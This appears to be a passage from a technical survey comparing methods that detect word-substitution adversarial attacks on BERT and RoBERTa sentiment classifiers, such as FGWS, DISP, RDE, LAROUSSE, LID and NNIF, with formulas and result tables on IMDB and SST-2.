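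In symbols, if X is the review as received, X′ the version with commoner words and y the label predicted for X, FGWS flags X when

f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ,

where f gives the class probabilities.

In one of Mozes and colleagues' examples, the original sentence praises a "smart sweet and playful" comedy. PWWS replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", and RoBERTa's prediction changed from positive to negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS changed both words back, and the prediction became positive again with 99.9% confidence, so the probability of "negative" fell by about 56 percentage points. Replacing a rare word in an unaltered review usually affects the prediction much less.

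Mozes and colleagues chose γ so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of the clean reviews in a validation set. To choose δ, they ran their simple attack on the validation reviews, replacing random words with the most damaging synonyms. FGWS therefore uses some attack examples for tuning, although *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) classes it among the detectors that need none.

The frequency rule contributes a lot to FGWS's performance. Mozes and colleagues tested a simpler method that replaces only words missing from the classifier's vocabulary, with random substitutes. On IMDB reviews that the genetic attack had altered to fool a word-CNN, this method had an F1 of 37.9%, compared with 83.5% for FGWS.

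### The token discriminator DISP

In *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019) built a detector called DISP. It uses a small logistic classifier to predict, from each token's hidden state, whether that token was altered. The hidden states come from DISP's own BERT model, so it doesn't need those of the classifier under attack.

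To repair the review, a second BERT model then masks each suspicious token, uses two tokens on either side to estimate the word vector that belongs there, and inserts the word with the nearest vector. Zhou and colleagues trained the discriminator on fresh random samples of character-level and word-level attacks in each pass through the data. DISP therefore depends much more on attack examples than FGWS does. It can also detect misspellings, which FGWS does not target.

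Zhou and colleagues report DISP's F1 scores for single tokens, which are not comparable with scores for whole reviews. When an attack replaced a word with one of its ten nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors, DISP's F1 was 51% on SST-2 and 20% on IMDB. Small error rates per token add up in long texts. If a discriminator wrongly flagged 1% of unaltered tokens, independently, it would flag at least one token in 17% of clean 19-token sentences and 93% of clean 262-token reviews.

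Their attacks were also fairly weak. They generated 50 altered versions of each text and used one that changed the prediction, or the one with the lowest confidence if none did. On IMDB, the neighbour attack reduced BERT's accuracy only from 94.3% to 86.2%, so most of the altered reviews were failed attacks.

Mozes and colleagues compared DISP with FGWS on whole reviews, using attacks on RoBERTa. Each detector wrongly flagged about 9% of clean reviews on IMDB and 11% to 12% on SST-2. The table gives their F1 scores in percent.

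| Attack | DISP, IMDB | FGWS, IMDB | DISP, SST-2 | FGWS, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, random synonyms | 73.6 | 86.6 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Random words, most damaging synonyms | 89.0 | 91.4 | 76.3 | 80.3 |
| Genetic | 78.3 | 85.4 | 67.7 | 67.7 |
| PWWS | 75.4 | 82.3 | 69.6 | 74.2 |

The best-known result for FGWS, an F1 of 91.4%, comes from the same kind of attack that Mozes and colleagues used to choose δ. DISP also had its best scores on this attack, so the attack may be easier to detect. FGWS scored between 67.7% and 85.4% on the genetic attack and PWWS, which are more realistic tests.

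Gao and colleagues found that two detectors, DISP and FGWS, scored lower when the test included failed attacks. With TextFooler attacking a BERT classifier on IMDB, DISP's F1 fell from 70.6% on successful attacks alone to 53.7% on all attacks, and FGWS's fell from 69.7% to 47.4%.

### Where the wording clues run out

Yoo and colleagues tested perplexity and FGWS on four attacks against BERT. They left out TF-adjusted on SST-2 because it had too few successes there. The figures are percentages, and TPR is measured at an FPR of 10%.

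| Dataset and attack | Perplexity, TPR | FGWS, TPR | Perplexity, AUC | FGWS, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, TextFooler | 48.7 | 84.6 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| IMDB, PWWS | 37.8 | 88.2 | 71.7 | 90.8 |
| IMDB, BAE | 27.0 | 62.1 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| IMDB, TF-adjusted | 24.5 | 72.6 | 67.9 | 78.4 |
| SST-2, TextFooler | 31.7 | 60.8 | 73.1 | 73.6 |
| SST-2, PWWS | 29.2 | 79.9 | 73.4 | 86.7 |
| SST-2, BAE | 22.2 | 34.7 | 67.0 | 60.3 |

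FGWS caught more attacks than perplexity in every test, but it did much worse on BAE than on PWWS. BAE's language model often suggests common words, so FGWS has fewer rare words to replace. Detection was also harder on SST-2's short sentences. Yin and colleagues' results for TextFooler on SST-2 were similar, with TPRs of 31.2% for perplexity and 62.9% for FGWS.

On SST-2, which detector is better sometimes depends on whether they are compared by TPR or AUC. FGWS caught almost twice as many of TextFooler's attacks as perplexity did, but the AUCs were practically equal. On BAE, FGWS had the higher TPR but the lower AUC. This is probably because FGWS leaves a review without rare words unchanged and gives it a score of zero, so it can't rank such reviews against each other. That lowers the AUC but doesn't affect the TPR at a threshold that only reviews with large drops in confidence exceed.

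An attacker could try to avoid FGWS by using only replacements that are as common as the original words. In preliminary experiments, Mozes and colleagues found that this made their attacks much less successful, because it left far fewer words to choose from. They did not establish how well FGWS detects the attacks that still succeed.

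## Fitting a model of normal hidden states

BAE often substitutes common words, so a detector that looks for rare words finds little. But the classifier's hidden states can be unusual even when every word in the review is ordinary. An operator can therefore record the classifier's hidden states on its training reviews, fit a statistical model to them, and flag new reviews whose hidden states are improbable under that model.

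This method needs no examples of attacks, so the operator doesn't have to guess which attack will come. It does need the training reviews, which Yoo and colleagues assume the operator has.

### Measuring distance from a cloud of reviews

Each training review gives one vector in the penultimate layer, and the vectors of one class form a cloud of points. The simplest model of such a cloud is a multivariate Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. It has a mean μ, the centre of the cloud, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the points spread in each direction. The distance of a new vector z from the centre, measured relative to that spread, is the Mahalanobis distance. Its square is

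d²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

In a two-dimensional cloud centred on (0, 0), with a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second, the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the centre in ordinary distance. But the squared Mahalanobis distance is 2²/4 = 1 for the first point and 2²/0.25 = 16 for the second. The first is one standard deviation from the centre, which is unremarkable, while the second is four, which is very unusual.

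The distance also determines the probability density that the Gaussian assigns to a point:

log p(z) = −½ d²(z) − ½ log det Σ + constant.

In the example, the density at (0, 2) is about 1,800 times lower than at (2, 0). Within one class, flagging low densities is therefore equivalent to flagging large Mahalanobis distances.

The detector needs a separate Gaussian for each class. A single Gaussian fitted to all reviews would be centred between the positive and negative ones, where few ordinary reviews lie and where altered ones may well end up. With one Gaussian per class, the detector compares each new review with the training reviews in its predicted class. For example, if an attack makes the classifier label a negative review as positive, the detector checks whether that review resembles the positive training reviews.

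Yoo and colleagues take this basic detector from a 2018 method for image classifiers by Lee and colleagues, who also trained a small classifier on the resulting scores using attack examples. Yoo and colleagues leave out that step and use the plain Gaussian as a baseline.

### What goes wrong in 768 dimensions

A covariance matrix for 768 numbers has 295,296 distinct entries. In Yoo and colleagues' experiments, the detector has to estimate them from 8,000 training texts, or about 4,000 per class in a two-class task. Many of the 768 numbers also rise and fall together, so the hidden states vary very little in some directions.

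The eigenvalues of Σ show how flat it is. They are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions, and the squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum over these directions:

d²(z) = Σᵢ (uᵢ · (z − μ))² / λᵢ,

where uᵢ is a direction and λᵢ its variance. (The large Σ here means "add up".) In the two-dimensional example, the eigenvalues are 4 and 0.25. For BERT and RoBERTa, Yoo and colleagues found eigenvalues as small as about 10⁻¹². A deviation of just 0.001 in such a direction adds a million to the squared distance.

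This is a problem because the mean and variances are only estimates. If they were exact, ordinary reviews would almost never deviate by 0.001 in that direction. In a simulation with 768 dimensions and perfectly Gaussian data, the estimated mean still had a relative error of about 0.001 after more than 16,000 samples. Yoo and colleagues calculate that dividing by the smallest eigenvalues can magnify an error of this size by a factor of up to about a billion. Random errors in a few directions with very little variance can therefore outweigh everything else in the score, for clean and altered reviews alike.

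Outliers cause a different kind of error. When Yoo and colleagues plotted BERT's hidden states for SST-2 in two dimensions, some training reviews lay far from both classes and a few lay among reviews of the other class. If 99% of a class's reviews have a variance of 1 in some direction, and the other 1% lie 10 units from their mean on the same side, the outliers almost double the estimated variance and pull the estimated mean towards them. An altered review 4 units out on that side would then score about 8 instead of 16, and might go undetected.

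### Robust Density Estimation

Yoo and colleagues' own detector, Robust Density Estimation (RDE), deals with the flat directions and the outliers in separate steps:

1. Run the classifier on 8,000 training texts and record the penultimate-layer vector of each.
2. Reduce each vector from 768 numbers to 100 with kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA).
3. For each class, find the most tightly packed half of the training points, and compute the mean and covariance from these points alone.
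4. Reduce the vector of a new review in the same way, and compute its density under the Gaussian of its predicted class.
5. Flag the review if the density is below a threshold.

Ordinary PCA keeps the directions in which the data vary most and drops the rest, including the nearly flat ones. Kernel PCA does the same after a non-linear transformation, so it can also capture curved patterns. It works from the similarity between each pair of training points, for which RDE uses the radial basis function

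k(a, b) = exp(−γ‖a − b‖²),

where γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The table of similarities for 8,000 texts has 64 million entries. Its size is why Yoo and colleagues use only a sample of the training data.

The third step uses the minimum covariance determinant, a method introduced by Rousseeuw in 1984, to find the subset of points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant is the product of the matrix's eigenvalues and measures the volume of the cloud of points, so this subset is the most compact. RDE uses the default subset size, which is a fraction (N + P + 1)/(2N) of the N points in P dimensions, or about 51% for 4,000 reviews and 100 dimensions. Checking every subset would take far too long, so the program starts from a trial subset, fits a Gaussian to it, keeps the points closest to the new centre, and repeats until the subset stops changing.

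The detector estimates the centre and spread from just over half of the reviews. The remaining reviews still count as normal, but they don't affect either estimate. Fitting the whole model takes about 25 seconds.

### How well RDE detects altered reviews

Yoo and colleagues' benchmark contains four attacks on four classifiers, on texts from IMDB, SST-2, the restaurant-review collection Yelp and the news collection AG-News. Their detection tests use BERT and RoBERTa as victims and omit the TF-adjusted attack on SST-2, which leaves 30 combinations of attack, classifier and dataset. RDE had a higher AUC than perplexity, FGWS and the plain Gaussian in 29 of them. In the other, PWWS against BERT on SST-2, FGWS had an AUC of 86.7% and RDE 86.6%, a difference well within the margin of error.

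The table gives the results on film reviews in percent, with each TPR at an FPR of 10%.

| Dataset and attack | Plain Gaussian, BERT, TPR | Kernel PCA only, BERT, TPR | RDE, BERT, TPR | RDE, BERT, AUC | RDE, RoBERTa, TPR | RDE, RoBERTa, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, TextFooler | 86.3 | 96.3 | 96.6 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 98.6 |
| IMDB, PWWS | 75.7 | 86.9 | 87.8 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 97.2 |
| IMDB, BAE | 81.8 | 92.5 | 93.8 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 97.6 |
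| IMDB, TF-adjusted | 88.3 | 98.2 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 98.8 | 99.0 |
| SST-2, TextFooler | 33.3 | 61.3 | 66.1 | 87.7 | 74.1 | 90.4 |
| SST-2, PWWS | 23.2 | 46.6 | 54.3 | 86.6 | 67.7 | 89.1 |
| SST-2, BAE | 32.6 | 45.4 | 48.0 | 81.0 | 52.0 | 80.6 |

On IMDB with BERT as the victim, RDE caught 93.8% of the reviews altered by BAE, compared with 62.1% for FGWS, so BAE's use of common replacement words did not protect it from a detector that uses hidden states. In the same setting, PWWS, which tends to insert rare words, was the hardest of the four attacks for RDE to detect. FGWS caught more PWWS texts than RDE did in five of the eight combinations that included this attack. The gap was small on IMDB but large on SST-2, where FGWS caught 79.9% of the attacks on BERT and RDE caught only 54.3%. The two detectors respond to different signals, so an operator might gain from running both.

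Most of the improvement over the plain Gaussian on IMDB comes from kernel PCA. Its non-linear transformation matters as well as the smaller number of dimensions. For TextFooler against BERT, ordinary PCA raised the TPR only from 86.3% to 89.5%, while kernel PCA raised it to 96.3%. Removing outliers then added 0.3 percentage points. Removing outliers helped more on the short sentences of SST-2, where the TPR for PWWS against RoBERTa was 33.1% with the plain Gaussian, 53.1% with kernel PCA and 67.7% with both steps. On AG-News, however, it slightly lowered the AUC in four cases.

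The plain Gaussian was unpredictable on Yelp. For RoBERTa, its AUC was between 94.5% and 96.3%, almost as good as RDE's. For BERT, it was only about 67% on every attack, while RDE's stayed between 94.9% and 96.4%. The two networks are similar, and nothing about the attacks explains the difference, which suggests that it comes from the numerical problems in the covariance matrix.

RDE is much weaker on SST-2 than on IMDB. At the same false alarm rate, it missed about half of BAE's altered sentences. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the shorter texts are the cause, but they don't test this. The classifiers also differ between the two datasets, so length may be only part of the reason.

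### Replacing the Gaussian with a depth score

A Gaussian cloud is symmetrical and has thin edges, but the hidden states of real reviews may have neither property. Colombo and colleagues built a detector, LAROUSSE, that doesn't assume the cloud has a particular shape. It uses a "data depth", a score between 0 and 1 that is high for points deep inside a cloud and low for points near its edge or outside it.

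Many depth scores are too slow to compute in 768 dimensions. LAROUSSE uses one that random sampling can approximate, the halfspace-mass depth. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The depth of a point x is

D(x) = the average share of training points in H,

where H ranges over random half-spaces that contain x.

Suppose five training reviews lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with boundaries at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. For a new review at 2, the side of each boundary that contains it holds four, three, three and four of the five training reviews, so its depth is 14/20 = 0.7. For a review at 9, the counts are four, three, two and one, which gives 10/20 = 0.5. A review at 90 would also score 0.5. An extreme value can therefore lower the depth by only a limited amount along any one line, but it can increase a Mahalanobis distance without limit.

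LAROUSSE repeats this for 10,000 random directions, each time projecting a random sample of 32 training vectors onto a line and placing a boundary at random. It then does the same for the new review, using only training vectors from the predicted class, and flags the review if the average is low. It doesn't estimate or invert a covariance matrix, so near-zero eigenvalues don't cause problems. Colombo and colleagues call the method free of hyperparameters, but it requires choosing the number of directions, the sample size, a setting for the boundaries and a threshold. They report that the first three have little effect on the result.

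They also point out that the score has no gradient, so an attacker can't use gradients against the detector. This has limited value against word substitutions, because attacks such as TextFooler and PWWS only query the classifier.

Their benchmark, STAKEOUT, combines IMDB, SST-2 and AG-News with nine attacks, some of which change characters. The table shows percentages averaged over all datasets and attacks. FPR is the false positive rate at a threshold that detects 90% of the attacks.

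| Score | Computed from | BERT, AUC | BERT, FPR | RoBERTa, AUC | RoBERTa, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Penultimate layer | 88.8 | 49.7 | 89.9 | 44.1 |
| Mahalanobis | Logits | 90.1 | 32.3 | 90.0 | 31.9 |
| Halfspace-mass | Penultimate layer | 92.0 | 32.1 | 93.4 | 29.0 |
| Halfspace-mass | Logits | 91.9 | 35.8 | 92.8 | 32.1 |

LAROUSSE, in the third row, had the best averages, but it still flagged about 30% of clean texts to catch 90% of attacks. If 1% of incoming reviews were adversarial, only about 3% of its flags would be correct.

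These results don't show that LAROUSSE is better than RDE, because the baseline it beat seems to be a simpler method. Colombo and colleagues say that their baseline follows Yoo and colleagues, but they describe a plain Mahalanobis distance for each class and don't mention kernel PCA or outlier removal. Their scores also fit the plain version. In Yoo and colleagues' tests on BERT with the same three datasets, the average AUC was 89.2% for the plain Gaussian and 93.7% for RDE. Colombo and colleagues' baseline reached 88.8%, and LAROUSSE 92.0%. The comparison is rough because the attacks differ between the studies, but it gives no reason to prefer LAROUSSE to the full RDE.

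The FPR also varied widely between attacks, from under 10% to over 70% on SST-2. Attacks that replace words or tokens were harder to detect than those that alter characters, so results for word substitution alone would probably be worse than the averages. Detection depended on the victim model too. A word-level attack by Kuleshov and colleagues was hard to detect when the victim was BERT, but LAROUSSE detected it with an AUC of over 96% when the victim was RoBERTa.

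In the table, the Mahalanobis score worked better on the sentiment classifier's two logits than on all 768 numbers of the penultimate layer. The halfspace-mass score worked better on the penultimate layer, but by less than one percentage point of AUC. The logits therefore already contain most of the information these detectors use.

### Do altered reviews look like texts from another domain?

A model of normal hidden states should also flag "out of domain" text, which comes from a different source than the training data, such as a news report or restaurant review posted on a film site. An operator might want to route such text elsewhere, but it is not a sign of an attack.

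In *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, Chiang and Lee (2022) tested whether the network treats out-of-distribution and adversarial texts alike. They fitted Gaussians to the hidden states at each of the twelve layers of BERT and RoBERTa, using 4,000 training texts per class. Then they scored clean texts, texts from other datasets and adversarial texts from Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, usually 500 of each.

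Texts from other domains could be distinguished from the training data starting at the first layer. The second layer separated them best, with an AUC of about 85% or more for every pair of datasets. In later layers, some of these texts came to resemble the training data. For a classifier trained on IMDB, restaurant reviews and the short sentences of SST-2, which also express opinions, became more similar to the training data, while news articles remained distinct.

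Adversarial texts showed the opposite pattern. In the first nine layers, they were practically indistinguishable from clean ones. The AUC rose abruptly from the tenth layer and was usually highest at the last, where it was at least 80% for most tests with TextFooler and PWWS and at least 70% for BAE. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020), which is not specifically about text, trains a separate model of normal data at each hidden layer and also reports that the deepest layers separate adversarial inputs best.

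So altered reviews do not look like reviews from another domain inside the network. One likely reason is that early hidden states mostly reflect the words and their immediate context, and the attacked reviews keep at least three quarters of their original words. A substitution that misleads the classifier has to affect the later layers, which prepare the classification. This may also explain why detectors such as RDE do well with the penultimate layer.

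Chiang and Lee use the difference to build a two-stage detector. The first stage flags texts with unusual hidden states at the second layer as coming from another domain. The second flags the remaining texts as adversarial if the classifier's highest class probability is low. Each threshold is set to flag 5% of clean texts. With BERT as the classifier, IMDB as the home domain and Yelp as the foreign one, the detector correctly sorted 78% to 83% of texts into clean, foreign-domain and adversarial groups when the attack was TextFooler, PWWS or BAE. It sorted 63% correctly when the attack was TF-adjusted, compared with about 33% for guessing.

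The first stage separated IMDB from SST-2 almost perfectly, although both consist of film reviews, probably because IMDB reviews are much longer. With a classifier trained on long reviews, this stage would therefore reject many unaltered one-sentence reviews as unlike the training data.

For the second stage, Chiang and Lee preferred the class probability to the Gaussian at the last layer because the probability generally worked better. Yoo and colleagues did not include this confidence baseline in their main comparison. The table gives the AUC of the baseline and of RDE, both for BERT and in percent.

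| Dataset and attack | Confidence, reported by Chiang and Lee | RDE, reported by Yoo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, TextFooler | 98 | 97.7 |
| IMDB, PWWS | 98 | 95.2 |
| IMDB, BAE | 97 | 96.9 |
| IMDB, TF-adjusted | 82 | 98.7 |
| SST-2, TextFooler | 90 | 87.7 |
| SST-2, PWWS | 88 | 86.6 |
| SST-2, BAE | 75 | 81.0 |

Confidence alone matched or beat RDE in five of the seven rows, but the comparison slightly favours confidence. Chiang and Lee took their clean texts from the originals of attacked texts, and the classifier had labelled all of those originals correctly. Yoo and colleagues' clean texts included misclassified ones, on which classifiers tend to be less confident.

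The large gap for TF-adjusted may also come from the choice of clean reviews. This attack flipped few of BERT's predictions, probably on reviews that BERT already classified with low confidence. Chiang and Lee compared the altered versions mainly with the originals of other successfully attacked reviews, so both groups would contain many low-confidence reviews. Yoo and colleagues compared them with ordinary reviews, most of which BERT classifies with high confidence. RDE's 98.7% may therefore partly reflect which reviews the attack was able to flip, rather than traces of the substitutions. Scoring the unaltered originals of those reviews with RDE would test this, because RDE should flag many of them too if it is detecting low-confidence reviews.

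### Predicting late layers from early ones

If an altered review looks normal in the early layers and abnormal in the last ones, a detector could look for a mismatch between the two. *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2025) proposes such a detector, called Layer Regression. An earlier version, *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2024), describes the method in detail.

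They take parts of the outputs of a few early or middle layers and join them into one vector v. A small neural network m with two hidden layers then learns to predict the penultimate-layer vector z from v. Its training uses only clean inputs. For a new input, the suspicion score is the mean squared prediction error,

s(x) = (1/D) ‖m(v) − z‖²,

where D is the length of z. The detector flags the input if the error is above a percentile of the errors on clean data. Unlike RDE, this method doesn't ask whether z is unusual in itself. A perfectly ordinary z can still be suspicious if the early layers pointed to a different one.

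Choosing the early layers that supply v involves a compromise. If v comes from the first layer, m has to approximate almost the whole network and makes large errors even on clean inputs. If v comes from just before the penultimate layer, the prediction is easy, but the attack has already changed v too. In a test on an image transformer under one common attack, the AUC was 70% with the first attention layer, 57% with the last, and 87% with the fifth to seventh together.

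Across six image classifiers and seven attacks, Layer Regression had an average AUC of 98.2% on ImageNet and 97.0% on CIFAR-100, two standard image collections. The best of seven other defences averaged 89.3% and 76.5%. Layer Regression took 0.4 milliseconds per image. The 2024 version adds tests on video, speech recordings and traffic signs, with average AUCs of 93%, 99% and 96%. None of its experiments uses a text classifier, and the claims in the 2025 version's abstract cover only images, video and audio. These results therefore don't show that the method works on film reviews, although the paper's title calls it "universal".

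Mumcu and Yilmaz's theoretical argument doesn't directly apply to text either. They assume that the attacker changes each input value by at most a small amount ε, so that the early layers barely change and the difference grows through the network. But replacing "magnificent" with "opulent" exchanges one word vector for another, which can be a large change from the start. Chiang and Lee's results give some reason to try the method anyway, since altered reviews look normal in BERT's early layers. However, Chiang and Lee compared each review with clean reviews in general, and a hidden state can look normal while being far from the original review's.

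Most of the image attacks push the network as far from the correct answer as the limit ε allows, and Layer Regression became slightly less accurate when ε was very small. Word-substitution attacks on reviews usually stop just past the boundary between the classes, so the mismatch between layers may be much smaller.

In the image tests, Mumcu and Yilmaz kept only the clean images that the classifier labelled correctly and the altered images that it labelled wrongly, so a detector could also do well by recognising ordinary classification errors. A trial on IMDB or SST-2 should include misclassified clean reviews and compare Layer Regression with RDE and the confidence baseline on the same attacks.

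## Training a detector on examples of attacks

RDE and LAROUSSE learn only from ordinary reviews, so they treat all deviations from normal hidden states alike. A detector that also learns from altered reviews can focus on the deviations that attacks cause. To train one, researchers attack their own classifier, label the original reviews "clean" and the altered ones "adversarial", and fit a second classifier to tell them apart.

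Training a detector on one attack can make it better at catching that attack but leave it poor at catching others, as a made-up example in two dimensions shows. Clean reviews form a round cloud centred on (0, 0), with a variance of 1 in every direction. Attack A moves the centre of the cloud to (3, 0), and attack B moves it to (0, 3). A detector trained on A flags reviews whose first coordinate is above 1.5. It catches 93% of A's reviews and wrongly flags 7% of the clean ones. It catches only 7% of B's reviews, because attack B doesn't change the first coordinate. A detector that flags reviews far from the centre of the clean cloud in any direction catches 81% of the reviews from each attack, while still wrongly flagging 7% of the clean ones.

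### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Liu and colleagues adapted one of their two detectors from a 2018 method for images by Ma and colleagues. It describes a review by how other reviews are arranged around it in the network's hidden layers. Let F(r) be the share of other reviews within distance r of a review x. The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of x at that distance is

LID = r F′(r) / F(r),

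where F′ is the derivative of F. The formula measures how quickly x gains neighbours as the distance grows. If the reviews lay evenly along a line, doubling the distance would double the number of neighbours, and on a flat surface it would quadruple it. In m dimensions, F(r) grows in proportion to rᵐ, and the formula gives m.

The detector estimates this from the k nearest neighbours of x:

LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ / rₖ)]⁻¹,

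where rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour and the sum runs from 1 to k. For three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, the logarithms of 1/4, 2/4 and 4/4 are −1.39, −0.69 and 0. Their average is −0.69, so the estimate is about 1.4. For neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4, the average is −0.14 and the estimate is about 7.1.

The estimate depends only on the ratios between the distances. Neighbours at 10, 20 and 40 also give 1.4, and neighbours at 0.03, 0.035 and 0.04 also give 7.1. Moving all the neighbours closer by the same factor doesn't change the estimate, and placing them at more similar distances makes it larger. Liu and colleagues remark that the estimate is smaller when the neighbours are "compact", which is wrong whether "compact" means closer or at more similar distances.

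LID can reveal an attack if ordinary reviews lie on or near a surface with few dimensions and the attack pushes a review off it. Suppose the review with neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 lies on a straight line with them. If an attack moves the review 5 units away at right angles to the line, the distances become 5.1, 5.4 and 6.4. The estimate rises from 1.4 to 7.5 because the distances are now closer to equal.

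Liu and colleagues compute one LID for each of BERT's twelve layers, using the hidden state of the marker at the front of the review. A logistic regression then combines the twelve numbers into a probability that the review is adversarial:

P(adversarial | x) = σ(b + w₁LID₁ + … + w₁₂LID₁₂),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Training sets the twelve weights and the constant b. The labelled attacks therefore determine which layers count and whether a high LID in each is suspicious. They also guide the choice of k, for which Liu and colleagues tried values from 10 to 1,000.

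### Distance to the nearest review with the same label

Their other detector, the MultiDistance Representation Ensemble Method (MDRE), uses only the single nearest training review. It assumes that the training reviews with the same predicted label form a group, and that an attack moves a review from its own group to the outskirts of the other one. A negative review that BERT now labels positive should then be farther from the nearest "positive" training review than its original was from the nearest "negative" one. For a review x and an encoder j, the distance is

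dⱼ(x) = min ‖hⱼ(x) − hⱼ(t)‖,

where hⱼ is the encoder's vector for a text and t ranges over the training reviews with the same predicted label as x.

MDRE computes this distance in four transformers (BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and BART) and feeds the four numbers to a logistic regression. Liu and colleagues use several transformers because no single one captures the meaning of a text perfectly. The operator has to run all four on every incoming review.

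### Influential training reviews

Tonni and Dras (2023), in *What Learned Representations and Influence Functions Can Tell Us About Adversarial Examples*, combined nearest neighbours with a measure of which training reviews shaped the classifier's verdict. An influence function estimates how the classifier's loss on a review x would change if a training review z counted slightly more during training:

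I(z, x) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the classifier's parameters and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A negative value means that z is helpful, because giving it more weight would lower the loss on x. A positive value means that z is harmful.

For an ordinary review, the influential training reviews should also be close neighbours in the hidden layers. For an adversarial review, the two groups should overlap less. The detector, called NNIF (nearest neighbour influence functions), uses this difference as follows:

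1. Compute the influence of 6,000 randomly chosen training texts on the incoming review.
2. Select the 500 most helpful and the 500 most harmful.
3. Look up how far each of these is from the review in the hidden layers, and where it ranks among the review's nearest neighbours.
4. Feed the 1,000 distances and 1,000 ranks to a logistic regression trained on clean and adversarial texts.

The first step is slow. The matrix H has one row and one column for each of the classifier's parameters, and BERT has about 110 million, so the program has to approximate H. To save time, Tonni and Dras limited their experiments to 10,000 clean and adversarial texts per attack.

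They also tested whether the influential reviews or the nearest neighbours differ more between an original text and its altered version. For each of 1,000 such pairs, they trained a small classifier to separate the training texts selected for the original from those selected for the altered version. On word substitutions in IMDB reviews, these classifiers were 78% accurate with influential texts and 56% with nearest neighbours, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of this difference may come from the flipped label alone, since the training reviews that support a "positive" prediction are probably mostly positive.

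### Results by type of attack

Liu and colleagues tested their detectors on IMDB against three kinds of attack on BERT. The character-level attack introduces up to 256 typos, the word-level attack is a version of the genetic attack, and the phrase-level attack translates text into other languages and back. Tonni and Dras repeated the first two attacks on the same dataset. The table gives the percentage of texts classified correctly as clean or adversarial, with equal numbers of each. "Mahalanobis" is a logistic regression on Mahalanobis distances from several layers.

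| Detector | Characters, Liu and colleagues | Words, Liu and colleagues | Phrases, Liu and colleagues | Characters, Tonni and Dras | Words, Tonni and Dras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISP | 89.4 | 77.1 | – | – | – |
| FGWS | – | 79.6 | – | – | 75.5 |
| LID | 91.4 | 84.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 | 67.5 |
| MDRE | 91.9 | 75.6 | 95.1 | 84.6 | 70.3 |
| Mahalanobis | – | – | – | 91.7 | 81.5 |
| NNIF | – | – | – | 100 | 89.9 |

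For every detector tested on more than one kind of attack, word substitution was the hardest to detect. Typing errors break words into unusual subword tokens, and back-translation can change every sentence, but word substitution leaves most of the review intact.

Liu and colleagues say that LID and MDRE beat the earlier detectors in all but one comparison. However, MDRE did worse than both DISP and FGWS at detecting word substitution in IMDB reviews. Adding three more encoders to BERT raised MDRE's accuracy on that task only from 75.4% to 75.6%, but raised it from 91.3% to 95.1% on back-translated reviews.

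The other encoders probably added little because most of the substitutions fooled only the BERT model under attack. RoBERTa classified 87.1% of the altered reviews correctly. Even a second BERT, fine-tuned with a different random seed and a different order of training reviews, got 70.0% right.

This suggests a much simpler detector, which flags a review when RoBERTa and the victim disagree about its label. It would catch 87.1% of the word-level attacks. RoBERTa misclassified about 1,170 of the 25,000 unaltered test reviews. Even if all of these were among the 9,627 originals of the attacked reviews, the detector would wrongly flag only 12% of the originals. Its accuracy would therefore be at least 87.5%, above LID's 84.1%, and it would need no training on attacks. It would fail on back-translated reviews, because RoBERTa classified only 32% of those correctly.

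LID and MDRE both did worse when Tonni and Dras ran them. On word substitutions, LID's score fell from 84.1% to 67.5%. Tonni and Dras attribute MDRE's lower scores to having less data to train the detectors, but this is probably not the main cause, because they still had 8,000 training texts and the logistic regressions have only 13 parameters for LID and five for MDRE. A smaller pool of neighbours, a different choice of k or the two extra layers they added to BERT could have had a larger effect. Whatever the cause, LID's results seem to depend heavily on the set-up.

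NNIF's best competitor on word substitutions was RSV, which replaces random words with synonyms and takes a vote over the resulting predictions. It reached 88.8% without learning from labelled attacks. With about 2,000 test texts, NNIF's lead of 1.1 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

Anyone repeating the experiment in which NNIF scored perfectly on typing errors should also confirm that influence is computed from the predicted label. The loss on a review depends on the label used to compute it, and an operator knows only the predicted label. If the experiment used the true label instead, the gradients would show whether the classifier was wrong, which would make detection far too easy.

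The Mahalanobis detector was 53.6% accurate on word substitutions when it used only the penultimate layer, which is hardly better than guessing. It reached 81.5% when it used several layers, with weights learned from labelled attacks. The penultimate layer can be more informative than this, though, as Yoo and colleagues' plain Gaussian caught most altered IMDB reviews from that layer alone.

Liu and colleagues' pseudocode draws 80% of all texts at random for training, without keeping an original and its altered version together. The training data would then include the other version of about four in five test reviews. LID and MDRE have too few parameters to memorise individual reviews, so this probably had little effect on their scores.

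### A second direction in the same space

The sentiment label depends on a review's position along a single direction in the space of BERT's summary vector. Raina and Gales use labelled attacks to find another direction in that space, one that separates altered reviews from clean ones. If h is the summary vector, their detector is

P(adversarial | x) = σ(w · h + b),

with 768 weights and one constant. It needs no neighbours, covariance matrix or second encoder.

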